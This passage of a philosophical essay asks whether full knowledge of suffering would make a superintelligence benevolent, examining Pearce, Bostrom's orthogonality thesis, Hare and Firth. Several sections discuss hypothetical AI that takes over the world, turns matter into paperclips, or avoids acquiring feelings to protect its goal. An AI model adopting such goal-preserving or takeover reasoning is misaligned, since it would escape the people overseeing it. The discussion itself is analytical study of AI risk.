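His argument also makes incomplete understanding look dangerous. In the slides for a talk, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he says that partial and selective empathy makes people better interrogators and torturers. A torturer who knows what his victim fears can use that knowledge to choose his threats. So an agent does not necessarily become kinder as it understands more, and one that understood nearly everything might be more dangerous than one that understood very little.

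Pearce also concedes that someone could program a system with no experiences to convert the world's matter into "dolorium", his name for matter arranged for suffering, without the system having any insight into what it was doing. In an interview in Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he says that no ordinary digital computer can become a unified mind with experiences. He expects full-spectrum superintelligences to be our own descendants, with rewritten genes and brain implants. His argument therefore offers no assurance about how a powerful machine that feels nothing would act.

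### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent has for its own sake. The name refers to axes at right angles on a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. Bostrom says "more or less any" because there may be exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to have a very complicated goal.

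His standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an artificial agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a paper of his from 2003. If such an agent became powerful enough, it might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, including the people who built it, though it wouldn't hate them. If the small sacrifice in the test choice were a single paperclip, with no later effect on production, it would keep the paperclip and let the million suffer.

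The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build such an agent or that most superintelligences would be like it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reads the thesis modestly, as saying that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system has any particular final goals, such as human welfare. *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis to philosophers who assume that a sufficiently clever machine would work out the right morality. It aims to make them argue for this assumption instead of treating it as the default.

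Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if there are moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to comprehend them. Similarly, he says Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays may be irrational but could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

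### Where Pearce and Bostrom disagree

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Pearce's criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence include much more, including the ability to take other people's perspectives and a way to distinguish the important from the trivial, though he grants that what matters is hugely contentious. An insentient machine that could outwit all of humanity would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but not in Pearce's. Both philosophers think such a machine might do terrible things, so they disagree largely about whether to call it superintelligent.

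Pearce came close to saying this himself on LessWrong, where he distinguished biological minds that feel pleasure and pain from hypothetical paperclip maximisers. He expected rational biological minds to phase out suffering. He struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but agreed that if one was feasible, the orthogonality thesis was most likely true.

The insentient machine doesn't refute the strong claim either, because it doesn't know what agony feels like and so lacks full information. A counterexample would be an agent that plans superbly, knows exactly what agony feels like, and still prefers paperclips. Pearce denies that such an agent is possible. Bostrom's thesis, read strictly, doesn't imply that it is, since the thesis concerns only skill at planning and related abilities. People who quote the thesis against Pearce therefore need a further argument about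 agents that understand experience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a discussion on LessWrong that a paperclip maximiser needs only an accurate model of how many paperclips each action would lead to, and a mechanism that selects the action with the highest number. It could work out how pain operates in human brains, and predict everything people would say about it, without having a system for pleasure and pain. If it still lacks knowledge because it doesn't know how pain feels, Yudkowsky said, then by the same standard humans don't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser, because if they did, they would feel compelled to make paperclips.

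An example supports the first part of his argument. Suppose someone credibly threatens to torture a child unless a compassionate superintelligence makes as many paperclips as it can. The superintelligence could work out a plan for making them. A paperclip maximiser could work out the same plan and carry it out without any threat, so the planning, at least, doesn't depend on compassion.

Pearce answered that understanding takes more than prediction. A zoologist might predict a bat's flight perfectly without knowing what echolocation is like for the bat. He also compared the paperclip maximiser to an inventor working on a perpetual-motion machine, who would stop if he really grasped the second law of thermodynamics. Pearce argued that the maximiser would also stop if it really grasped agony.

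The comparison with the bat is fair, but the one with the inventor isn't. The inventor stops because he wants a machine that works and has learned that his won't. Learning how agony feels wouldn't show the maximiser that its factories will fail to produce paperclips. It would stop only if it already cared about the agony or if the experience made it care.

Pearce does think the experience would make it care, and he tried to answer Yudkowsky's point about paperclips in terms of experience too. If there were a feeling of "clippiness" that made paperclips seem supremely valuable, a person could understand it by adding a new module to their brain. That person would then have two scales of value, one from agony to bliss and the other for paperclips. Pearce asked how they could choose between the two and admitted that he was "floundering". His best guess was that nature contains only one scale,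 from pain to pleasure, and that nothing could matter to a mind without it.

He supports this guess with the case of a man whom experimenters have conditioned to adore paperclips. Drugs that block the brain chemicals involved in reward would end his adoration, and he would realise that paperclips had seemed valuable only because thoughts of them were connected to his pleasure system. Agony, by contrast, feels bad without a connection to any external object.

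This seems plausible for creatures whose motives work as ours do, but Yudkowsky's maximiser selects actions that lead to more paperclips without adoring them, so it has no adoration for a drug to remove. Suppose its engineers gave it a part that feels everyone's agony but has no influence on what it does. Some commenters on LessWrong thought an accurate simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer in this way. Pearce could deny that the whole system understands agony, since his criteria require a unified self. Gularte similarly appealed to unity to rule out Caligula. But if a mind counts as unified only when every feeling can affect its choices, Pearce has made the link between understanding and motivation true by definition.

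### Modelling a feeling without having it

G Gordon Worley III objected to the argument in a comment under *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an extract from Pearce's essay on the blog Qualia Computing. He wrote that the argument assumes other minds would model people as humans do, by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves. Without that assumption, he saw no reason to expect empathy.

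*Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, on the same blog, describes a different kind of machine, which designs nanotechnology and takes over the world without ever suspecting that anyone has feelings. It doesn't need to experience people's feelings because it can predict what they will do well enough from a statistical model of their past behaviour.

The blog's host replied to Worley that such a machine could have enormous power over the future, but wouldn't be a full-spectrum superintelligence, because it couldn't understand every subjective point of view. Pearce would probably agree, given what he says about the bat.

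This reply keeps the link between understanding and concern, but gives up much of the link between intelligence and understanding. A machine could keep getting better at prediction and planning without ever acquiring feelings. It might acquire them if they turned out to be the most efficient way to predict people. But if a paperclip maximiser foresaw that feelings would make it care about people, it would have a reason to avoid acquiring them, because caring might mean fewer paperclips. It would then resemble the players in Dana's game who didn't click the button, although their motive may have been to protect their self-image.

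### Other answers to orthogonality

David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), connects the issue to the dispute between Hume and Kant. If Hume was right, intelligence doesn't settle an agent's values. If Kant was right that rationality requires morality, a sufficiently rational machine might be moral whatever its designers intended. That would be good for the million, but it would give little support to the idea that an agent helps because it understands how agony feels, since a Kantian machine could save them because reason required it, without ever having felt pain.

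In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how people use Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that AI is dangerous. The common argument is that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control, and that it might then pursue any goal. They say the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. A generally intelligent agent could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. If the two premises rely on different kinds of intelligence, the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could still do great damage.

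Even so, an agent that can question its goal may still keep it. The maximiser would need some standard by which to judge paperclips, and if its only standard was the number of paperclips, its goal would meet that standard. The ideally coherent Caligula also reflects on his aims and endorses them. Müller and Cannon give a reason to doubt that a generally intelligent agent must keep a foolish goal, but the strong claim requires the agent to end up with one particular goal.

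*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction but keeps Bostrom's thesis. It reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, and rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. The ability Pearce describes, to tell the important from the trivial, would count as wisdom here. According to the paper, wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence, which would make it hard to test whether the two increase together.

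*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks orthogonality more directly, calling the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but even if evolved intelligence always comes with values, those values can cause a good deal of suffering, as when a cat meets its needs by catching mice. Pearce himself thinks evolution made us self-centred.

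*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, suggests from its experimental results that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. It attributes 14.8% of bad decisions by fictional machines to misread instructions and only 0.5% to a lack of empathy, though these figures reflect novelists' choices more than the behaviour of real machines. Systems trained on human writing could also have acquired common sense from that writing, and not simply by becoming more intelligent. Evidence about what is likely also cannot settle the strong claim, which is about what is possible.

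### People who feel what they see

Pearce's best evidence that feeling everyone's pain would make a mind kind comes from people with two unusual conditions. In mirror-touch synaesthesia, seeing someone else touched feels like being touched, and in mirror-pain synaesthesia, seeing someone hurt causes pain. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes two explanations, which could both be true. Brain regions that process touch may be overactive, or these people may distinguish less sharply between themselves and others and so attribute other people's experiences to themselves.

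Pearce calls mirror-touch synaesthesia "a tantalising hint" of what a full-spectrum superintelligence could do. He thinks a form of it that covered every feeling would make deliberate unkindness practically impossible. He also thinks mirror-touch synaesthetes couldn't run slaughterhouses or death camps. Existing synaesthetes could still do harm, he says, because their cognitive limitations prevent them from acting rationally for everyone's well-being.

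Studies disagree about whether these people are unusually empathetic. *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that these people report stronger emotional reactions to others and recognise subtle facial expressions better. But they do no better than other people on tests of working out what someone is thinking, and they score lower on a measure of social skills. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) found no superior empathy in the largest sample tested until then. It also found that the condition can occur with autism. That overlap is awkward for Pearce, who uses "autistic" as a label for intelligence that is blind to other minds.

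Feeling someone's pain might still make people more generous. An earlier study by Ioumpa's group found that synaesthetes gave more money to a stranger in a game of dividing a sum. The 2024 experiment tested whether they would also pay to reduce someone's pain. Thirteen women who said they had mirror-pain experiences took part, along with 18 who said they didn't. On each of 60 trials, a participant watched a video of another woman receiving an electric shock to the hand or a slap with a belt. The participant then received six credits and could give up any number of them to make the next shock or slap milder, by one point per credit on a ten-point scale. She kept a tenth of the value of her remaining credits, so giving up every credit would have cost her 36 euros over the whole experiment. The victim was really working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos in advance.

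As the victim's pain increased, the synaesthetes raised their donations more steeply than the other women. This is some evidence for Pearce, and the experiment resembles the test choice because the sacrifices were small. But the groups were also small, and the researchers classified participants by a yes-or-no question at the end of the experiment. A woman who had just given generously might have been more likely to say she feels other people's pain. A separate questionnaire partly supported the classification.

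The design also leaves the synaesthetes' motive unclear. After each donation, the participant had to watch the victim receive the next shock or slap, and she could not choose to keep the money and stop watching. If seeing it hurt her too, donating eased her own pain as well as the victim's.

### Leaving when it is easy to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to separate these motives. In the first of two that he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched what they believed was live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks that she found very unpleasant. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the women could leave after watching two of the ten planned rounds of shocks, while the other half would have to watch all ten if they refused. The researchers also told half of each group that Elaine's values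 and interests were much like the women's own, expecting this to make them more concerned about her.

Among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, 7 of the 11 who would have to keep watching offered to take her place, but only 2 of the 11 who could leave did. Among those who thought Elaine was like them, 9 of the 11 who would have to keep watching offered, as did 10 of the 11 who could leave.

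In the second experiment, Batson's team gave 48 women an inactive pill and used a false description of its effects to influence how they interpreted their reactions to Elaine. Among the women led to see their reaction mainly as personal distress, three quarters helped when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only a third helped when they could leave. Among those led to see it mainly as concern for Elaine, 83% helped even when they could leave.

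Batson concluded that distress and concern produce different motives. A distressed person wants to end her own discomfort, which she can do by helping or by leaving, while a concerned person wants the victim to be better off, which leaving doesn't achieve. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that concern may reflect a sense of oneness with the victim, in which case helping her would partly be helping oneself. But even on that account, being upset by someone's suffering isn't enough to make a person stay.

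The distressed women may not have felt a copy of Elaine's pain, so the experiments don't show directly what a mind with Pearce's powers would do. But they suggest that Pearce faces the same problem as Atiq, because an agent upset by someone's agony can end its own discomfort without helping. A mind that could rewrite itself could numb itself to other people's pain, and Pearce doesn't explain why it would want to stay full-spectrum if numbing itself was easier than saving the million.

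Pearce's hopes for the future make the problem worse. He wants our descendants to redesign themselves so that they are physically incapable of unpleasant experience. Suppose they succeed and then discover a distant world where a million beings will be in agony for years. By his standard, minds that can't suffer can't represent agony adequately, so our descendants would know about this agony only as Mary knew about red before she left her room. He could say that they would restore their capacity to suffer in order to understand it, but they would already need a reason to want to understand. He could also say that they would help because they remembered why their ancestors had abolished suffering, but then they would be helping without the understanding that was supposed to make them care.

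Whether people help also depends on how much they would have to give up. In 1983 Batson's group reported that when the shocks sounded especially painful, even women who had mainly felt concern for Elaine seemed to put themselves first. This finding matters more for cases where preventing the suffering would require a great sacrifice than for the test choice.

Pearce recognises that understanding may not lead to action, at least in humans. He wrote on LessWrong that "there is no guarantee" that people will act on a greater capacity to take others' perspectives, though he thought greater empathetic concern made action more likely. His example was factory farming, which had kept growing even as people became more concerned about animals.

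## The ideal observer and the archangel

Pearce blamed Jane's choice of a hamburger on the illusion that she is the centre of the world, but it was hard to find a false belief she held. According to the Impartiality premise, full information leaves no ground for giving suffering less weight because it is someone else's, so Jane must be missing something. Two twentieth-century philosophers imagined judges without her bias. Roderick Firth made impartiality part of his judge's description. R. M. Hare tried to derive it, arguing that anyone who knew enough and asked what they ought to do would have to count everyone's preferences equally.

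### What Firth put into his observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth proposed that moral statements are about how any ideal observer would react. On his account, calling an act right means that any such observer would react to it with something like approval. This observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

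The observer is omniscient, so it knows how many beings will be in agony, for how long, and what would have to be sacrificed to prevent it. Firth excluded ethical facts from this knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right. The observer is also omnipercipient, which means its imagination is unlimited and it can picture all these facts at once, as vividly as if it were there. Together, these two traits come close to full information in the strong claim's sense, if one mind could hold so much.

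A disinterested observer has no interests in particular people or things as such. A mother who wants her son to win a scholarship because he is *her* son has such an interest, while a stranger who wants the poorest candidate to win does not. A dispassionate observer lacks the corresponding emotions, such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. So the observer can't favour keeping the money because the money is its own, or let the million suffer because one of them once insulted it. A consistent observer reacts to the same act in the same way every time, which excludes the alternating Caligula, who would save the million during a minute of agony and abandon them during the next.

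Firth listed disinterestedness separately from knowledge. He would not have needed to if knowing and vividly imagining everything were enough to make an observer disinterested. His list doesn't prove that an observer could have this knowledge and still favour itself, but if one could, a defender of the strong claim can't derive impartiality from information alone.

Disinterestedness would not be enough for the strong claim anyway. An observer that gave no weight to anyone's agony, including its own, would be impartial, and so would one that enjoyed everyone's agony equally. Only the last trait on the list excludes these observers. It gives Firth's observer an ordinary human psychology, which includes a dislike of seeing others in agony.

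*The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) points out that Firth considered adding love and compassion to the ideal observer's traits. He decided that they make someone a better person but not necessarily a better judge, because their value to a judge seems to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. This is plausible for human judges, who usually have some sympathy to begin with. But if a judge has none, more knowledge and less bias will only make it equally indifferent to everyone.

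Campbell's own observer is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal", with the simplest psychology that allows for the other three traits. It lacks ordinary human feelings, so Campbell has to add benevolence explicitly, defining it as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Firth avoided the word, but his observer has something similar because it is normal.

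Other theorists also rely on the observer's resemblance to us. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) answers critics who doubt that humans could know how an omniscient judge would react. He says we can predict a bat's reactions without having echolocation, and that we can explain our verdict on a case by noting that it involves torture, which an ideal observer will dislike just as we do. That prediction seems safe if the observer feels as humans do. Kawall's own theory makes the observer virtuous as well as omniscient.

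Critics often call ideal observer theories circular. As Taliaferro (2005) describes the charge in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, impartiality is itself a moral ideal, so a theory that builds it into the observer can't explain what it is to be morally ideal. Taliaferro replies that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable, which suggests that it is not an obvious moral ideal. This reply may save the theory as an account of moral language. It doesn't help a defender of the strong claim, who needs impartiality to result from what the observer knows, not to be added as a separate trait, whether moral or not.

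### Whether two ideal observers could disagree

Richard Brandt admired Firth's theory, and Kawall quotes a long list of merits that Brandt found in it in 1955, including that it explains why our sympathies are properly engaged when we think about ethics. But Brandt objected that two observers could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently to the same act. Normal people raised in different societies learn to be shocked by different things, and it isn't obvious that omniscience or a vivid imagination would undo this.

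Brandt had a real example from his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to their legs and played with them so roughly that few survived long, and adults did not seem to object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none. He tentatively concluded that the Hopi and their critics agreed about what happened to the birds and disagreed about whether it mattered. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has since questioned whether an outsider's interviews could establish this. Even if Brandt was right about their beliefs, he did not show that the adults had vividly imagined being the bird.

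Firth published a reply in the same year. Under his definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If Brandt were right, and one observer approved of the children's game while another disapproved, the game would be neither right nor wrong. The definition would still be correct, but fewer moral statements would be true than people suppose.

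Among later defenders of the theory, Thomas Carson developed a version that accepts disagreement between observers, while Taliaferro argued that there is no reason to expect any. The strong claim can't accommodate disagreement the way Firth's definition can. If two judges know everything about the agony of the million and only one is against it, the claim is false, however we then define "right".

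### Hare's archangel

Hare hoped to derive impartiality rather than list it as a separate requirement. He had spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese, including eight months of forced labour on the railway from Siam to Burma, and he wanted to show that moral questions have rational answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* traces his argument to two claims about the word "ought".

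One of Hare's claims is that moral judgements are prescriptive. To agree sincerely that someone ought to do something is to want it done, with a desire that overrides one's others. Most internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, so Hare's version would also give a defender of the strong claim much of the Priority and Action premises. An obvious objection is that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. Hare answered that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense.

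The other claim is that moral judgements are universal, meaning they cannot depend on which particular people are involved. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle under which C should imprison B, which B is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument would work even if B owed nothing, because the principle would still cover the hypothetical case in which B was in A's position.

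In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare turns this into an argument for utilitarianism and imagines a being, the archangel, who could carry out the reasoning perfectly. The web page *R.M. Hare* quotes his description of archangels as having "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". Hare thought people should mostly follow simple principles, because they are ignorant and good at deceiving themselves, and should reason like archangels only when choosing those principles.

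Suppose a torturer's pleasure has a strength of 4 and his victim's aversion has a strength of 100. If the torturer reasons like an archangel, he goes through these steps:

1. He represents the victim's situation to himself fully, including how much the victim wants the pain to stop. Hare says that this gives him an equally strong aversion to undergoing the torture himself if he were in the victim's place and had the victim's preferences. He now has a preference of 4 for the actual torture and an aversion of 100 to the hypothetical one.
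2. He asks whether he ought to torture the victim. If he says yes, he prescribes torture for every case of exactly this kind, including the one in which he is the victim.
3. He can't prescribe torture for one case and forbid it for the other, so he weighs his two preferences together. The result is 4 − 100 = −96, and he concludes that he ought not to do it.
4. If the act affects more people, he does the same for each of them. In the end he gives every preference the weight it would have if it were his own, and chooses whatever satisfies preferences most on the whole.

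The torturer started with his own preferences, learned what the torture was like, and used a moral word according to its meaning. Nobody told him to be impartial. If every step is sound, full information produces impartiality, at least in people who make moral judgements.

### Wanting something for the case in which I am you

In a 1988 essay on Hare's argument, Allan Gibbard named its first step the principle of conditional reflection. The principle implies only that the torturer has a preference about a hypothetical case in which the victim's pain is his own. It doesn't imply that he feels the victim's actual pain, or even that he wants it to stop. Hare therefore claims less at this step than Atiq, who argues that acquaintance with someone's suffering would motivate us to relieve it.

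This modest demand fits much of what people feel about their own futures. Someone who vividly imagines tomorrow's toothache normally wants to avoid it. Hare, like Atiq, held that suffering includes the wish to be rid of a pain. He insisted that to fully represent another person's situation, one must feel that person's preference as strongly as they do.

Still, people sometimes know what they would want in a situation and now want the opposite for it. Ulysses knew that he would beg his crew to untie him when he heard the Sirens, so he ordered them beforehand to ignore him. This is a case of temptation, and Hare could say that the later plea still counted for something but Ulysses' other preferences outweighed it. Parfit's man who doesn't care about his future Tuesdays is harder to explain, since he has no preference at all against an agony that he knows will be his. If such a man is possible,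 the step from knowing a preference to sharing it fails even within a single life.

Hare's answer depends on his claim that the meaning of the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that to think of someone as myself is already to adopt that person's preferences. On his view, when I suppose that I am Napoleon at Waterloo, I thereby prescribe that, other things being equal, Napoleon should get what he wants in that situation. By this standard, the Tuesday man does not really think of the person who will suffer on Tuesday as himself.

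The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution as audacious as it is elegant, but raises a difficulty about the supposed situation. If my being Napoleon is a genuine possibility, like my being in Paris, it's hard to see how logic could dictate what I want for that case, since I can want whatever I like for the case in which I am in Paris. If it isn't a genuine possibility, nothing in it could threaten me. Zeno Vendler urged Hare to separate the plausible idea that "I" only picks out the speaker from the much stranger idea that it names a bare subject who could have been anybody. Hare held that he might have been Napoleon, and even that he could consider being a stove or a mountain, though he said he couldn't care what happened to him if he were one.

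It would be more natural to say that I can imagine what being Napoleon was like without supposing that I might have been him. This could well give me mixed feelings about the outcome of Waterloo. But mixed feelings are a psychological effect that most people would have and some wouldn't, as with the offenders whose brains responded less until someone asked them to empathise. Such feelings would support the tendency claim, but Hare was looking for something that no rational person could avoid.

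### From the hypothetical case to the actual one

Suppose the first step works and the torturer would hate to be in the victim's place. He can still say that he isn't in it. His preference of strength 4 concerns what happens now, while his aversion of strength 100 concerns a situation that will never arise. Similarly, a person may want an umbrella if it rains and no umbrella if it's dry, and these wants don't compete on a dry day.

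This gap in the argument is called the No-Conflict Problem, and Hare's sympathisers have worked to close it. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) says that Hare treats moral thinking as a series of thought experiments that change the thinker's preferences. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had proposed a solution in 1996. When Rabinowicz re-examined it, he found that it led to several difficulties, and he then considered a different idea, suggested by Daniel Elstein.

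Hare relies on universality to connect the two cases. The torturer may try to escape with a very detailed rule, such as "anyone exactly like me may torture anyone exactly like my victim." The rule names nobody, so it is universal in Hare's sense. But it also applies to the imaginary case in which he and his victim have swapped all their characteristics. If he says that he ought to torture his victim, he has to accept being tortured in that case.

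This does bring the preferences into conflict, because he now needs one verdict for both cases, but it doesn't settle how he should reach it. Hare has him add the two strengths as if both cases were equally important to him, but he could insist that the actual case matters far more. If he gave the hypothetical case 1% of the weight of the actual one, his aversion would count for 1, the total would be 4 − 1 = 3, and he would prescribe torture for both. He would accept the hypothetical torture because he doesn't expect to undergo it. If he gave it more than 4% of the weight, his aversion would outweigh his preference for torture. The example therefore doesn't require equal weight, but universality alone doesn't seem to guarantee even 4%.

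One way to get equal weight is to suppose that the torturer doesn't know which of the two people he will be. The economist John Harsanyi, who also argued for utilitarianism, similarly imagined a person choosing as though he had the same chance of being anyone affected. With equal chances, the torturer would expect half of 4 minus half of 100, which is −48, and would choose against torture out of self-interest. But this works by taking information away. A fully informed torturer knows that he is the torturer, so his chance of being the victim is zero. In Hare's argument the torturer does know who he is, which makes it the right kind of argument for the strong claim but also leaves the gap.

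### The amoralist and the fanatic

Hare accepted that even a perfect version of the argument would apply only to people who ask what they ought to do. If B decides to put A in prison and makes no claim about what he ought to do, there may be nothing to say to him. Hare allowed that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements. He had to allow this because he agreed with Hume that no statement of fact entails an "ought".

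An amoralist could therefore know everything the archangel knows. He could do the calculation himself, get −96, and still torture his victim without contradicting anything he has said. Unlike the amoralists in the dispute over internalism, he makes no moral judgements at all. Hare argued that most people would be unwise to live like this, because people with firm moral habits tend to do better. But this advice applies to people who depend on their neighbours' goodwill, and a being powerful enough to need nobody could ignore it.

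In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, Hare described the same limit with an example from the war. An interpreter in a Japanese prison camp is trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the railway. He gets the commander to visualise what each course of action will do to the men, without mentioning any mysterious moral properties, so that the commander knows what he is choosing. After that, Hare writes, "I can only leave him to choose". Although Hare had been a prisoner on that railway, he did not claim that a commander who saw everything would have to spare the sick.

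The fanatic is a different kind of exception, because he does make moral judgements and is willing to live by them. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare admitted that his argument did not work against someone so devoted to an ideal that he would sacrifice his own interests to it. If B believes strongly enough that debtors deserve a hard time, he can agree that C should imprison him too.

Hare later tried to make his argument apply to the fanatic by treating an ideal as one more preference, whose moral weight depends on its strength and on how many people share it. Suppose the torturer's ideal is that his victim deserves to suffer, and it has a strength of 30. The victim's aversion of 100 outweighs it, and a torturer who insisted on his ideal anyway would be giving it extra weight because it was his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism. If the ideal had a strength of 150, the calculation would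 favour torture. Hare thought such fanatics possible but improbable, since a fanatic would have to prefer that he himself be tortured, rather than go free, if he were in the victim's position.

Many fanatics would object to having their ideals measured in this way. A man who thinks justice requires punishment doesn't base that belief on how much he wants people punished. Reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel complained that Hare's view makes all fundamental moral disagreements illusory. If Hare is right, two people who are both really making moral claims can disagree only because they differ about the non-moral facts or because someone has made a mistake in logic. Nagel found this implausible, and the fanatic is a good example of why. He may know all about the suffering, reason carefully, and still believe that something else matters more.

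### Twenty-six torturers

The archangel adds up preferences regardless of whose they are. Suppose the torturer's preference for the torture has a strength of 4 and the victim's aversion to it has a strength of 100. If 25 spectators each enjoyed the torture as much as the torturer does, the preferences for it would total 26 × 4 = 104, and the archangel would approve of it.

Rawls's objection to C. I. Lewis, that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another, applies to the archangel too. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls said that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. If a single person felt all 104 units of pleasure and all 100 units of pain, she might reasonably think the pleasure worth the pain. But in the example, the pleasure is divided among 26 people who each have a mildly enjoyable afternoon, while one other person is in agony and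 gets nothing in return.

Hare thought this objection misunderstood him. In his view, giving equal weight to the equal preferences of different people takes each of them seriously and doesn't require forgetting that they are different people. He is right that the archangel doesn't mistake 27 people for one. But the critics' point is that the spectators' pleasure doesn't compensate the victim, and giving equal weight to preferences doesn't change that.

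The example becomes more disturbing if the archangel also counts people's preferences about things they will never experience. Hare was inclined to count all preferences, including those about other people's lives, though at times he spoke only of interests. Suppose that each of the million victims in the test choice has an aversion of strength 100, for a total of 100 million. If eight billion people who would never meet the victims each had a faint wish of strength 0.02 for them to suffer, those wishes would total 160 million. An archangel who counted these wishes would let the agony happen, while one who counted only preferences about people's own experiences would ignore them.

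The separateness of persons also bears more directly on the Impartiality premise. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it obvious that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. He concluded that a person could reasonably care about the quality of his own life in a way that he didn't care about anyone else's, and he never found an argument that would force an egoist to change his mind. A fully informed torturer knows that the agony belongs to someone else. An egoist will say that this fact gives the torturer the ground for partiality that the premise says he lacks. A defender of the premise would have to show either that this separateness isn't a fact, as some philosophers who doubt the boundaries between selves have tried to do, or that it is unimportant. Hare's argument shows at most that the torturer can't cite it in a moral judgement.

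### What the two judges do

Firth's observer would disapprove of anyone who kept the money in the test choice, and would pay if the choice were its own. It imagines the million vividly, has no special attachment to its own savings, and minds agony as a normal person does. A cold observer that was equally informed and unbiased would not object to the agony.

The archangel would make the sacrifice because the victims' combined preferences are far stronger than its own. If its aversion to the sacrifice has a strength of 5 and each of a million victims has an aversion of strength 100, it compares 5 with 100 million and concludes that it ought to make the sacrifice. Hare counted partiality to oneself among the human weaknesses that archangels lack, so nothing stops it from acting on this conclusion. Because it weighs all preferences and not just those about agony, it would make the sacrifice only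 as long as no stronger preferences counted against it.

A being with all the archangel's knowledge could reach the same figures and still keep its money if it never asked what it ought to do. Hare could say that it had opted out of morality, but not that it was ignorant or had made a mistake in logic.

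## A bodhisattva who sees no boundary between selves

Hare's torturer can always answer that the agony belongs to somebody else. One reply is to deny that this is an important fact. A fully informed agent would know what a self is, and perhaps anyone who knew that would stop treating the boundary between themselves and others as a reason to care less.

Buddhists have argued along these lines for more than a thousand years. In Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that spread to Tibet and East Asia, a bodhisattva is a being who seeks awakening for the sake of all others. The *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a Sanskrit poem by the Indian monk Śāntideva, is one of the most admired guides to this way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates him to the late seventh to mid-eighth century.

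### Suffering without an owner

In the poem's eighth chapter, Śāntideva tells his readers to meditate on how alike they and others are. Everyone dislikes fear and suffering, he says, so why should I protect only myself? Someone could object that other people's suffering doesn't hurt me. Śāntideva replies that the suffering of my future body doesn't hurt me now either, and I still guard against it. He adds that the hand protects the foot, even though the foot's pain doesn't belong to the hand.

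He then denies that suffering has an owner. His commentator Prajñākaramati compares a person to a line of ants. The line is nothing more than ants one behind another, and a person is only a series of moments and a collection of parts. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) translates Śāntideva's denial as "The one for whom there is suffering does not exist."

As an argument, the passage goes roughly like this:

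1. A person is a series and a collection, and neither is a real thing over and above its members.
2. So no suffering really has an owner.
3. If suffering has no owner, none of it differs from the rest by being mine.
4. Everyone agrees that we should remove at least some suffering.
5. So we should remove all of it, simply because it is suffering.

If the argument works, Impartiality follows from knowledge, because an agent who understood selves would have no reason to discount the agony of the million. Lele, in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics*, discusses a companion argument that, because causes determine what people do, we shouldn't get angry. An agent who also accepted this argument would find it harder to let the million suffer on the ground that they deserved it.

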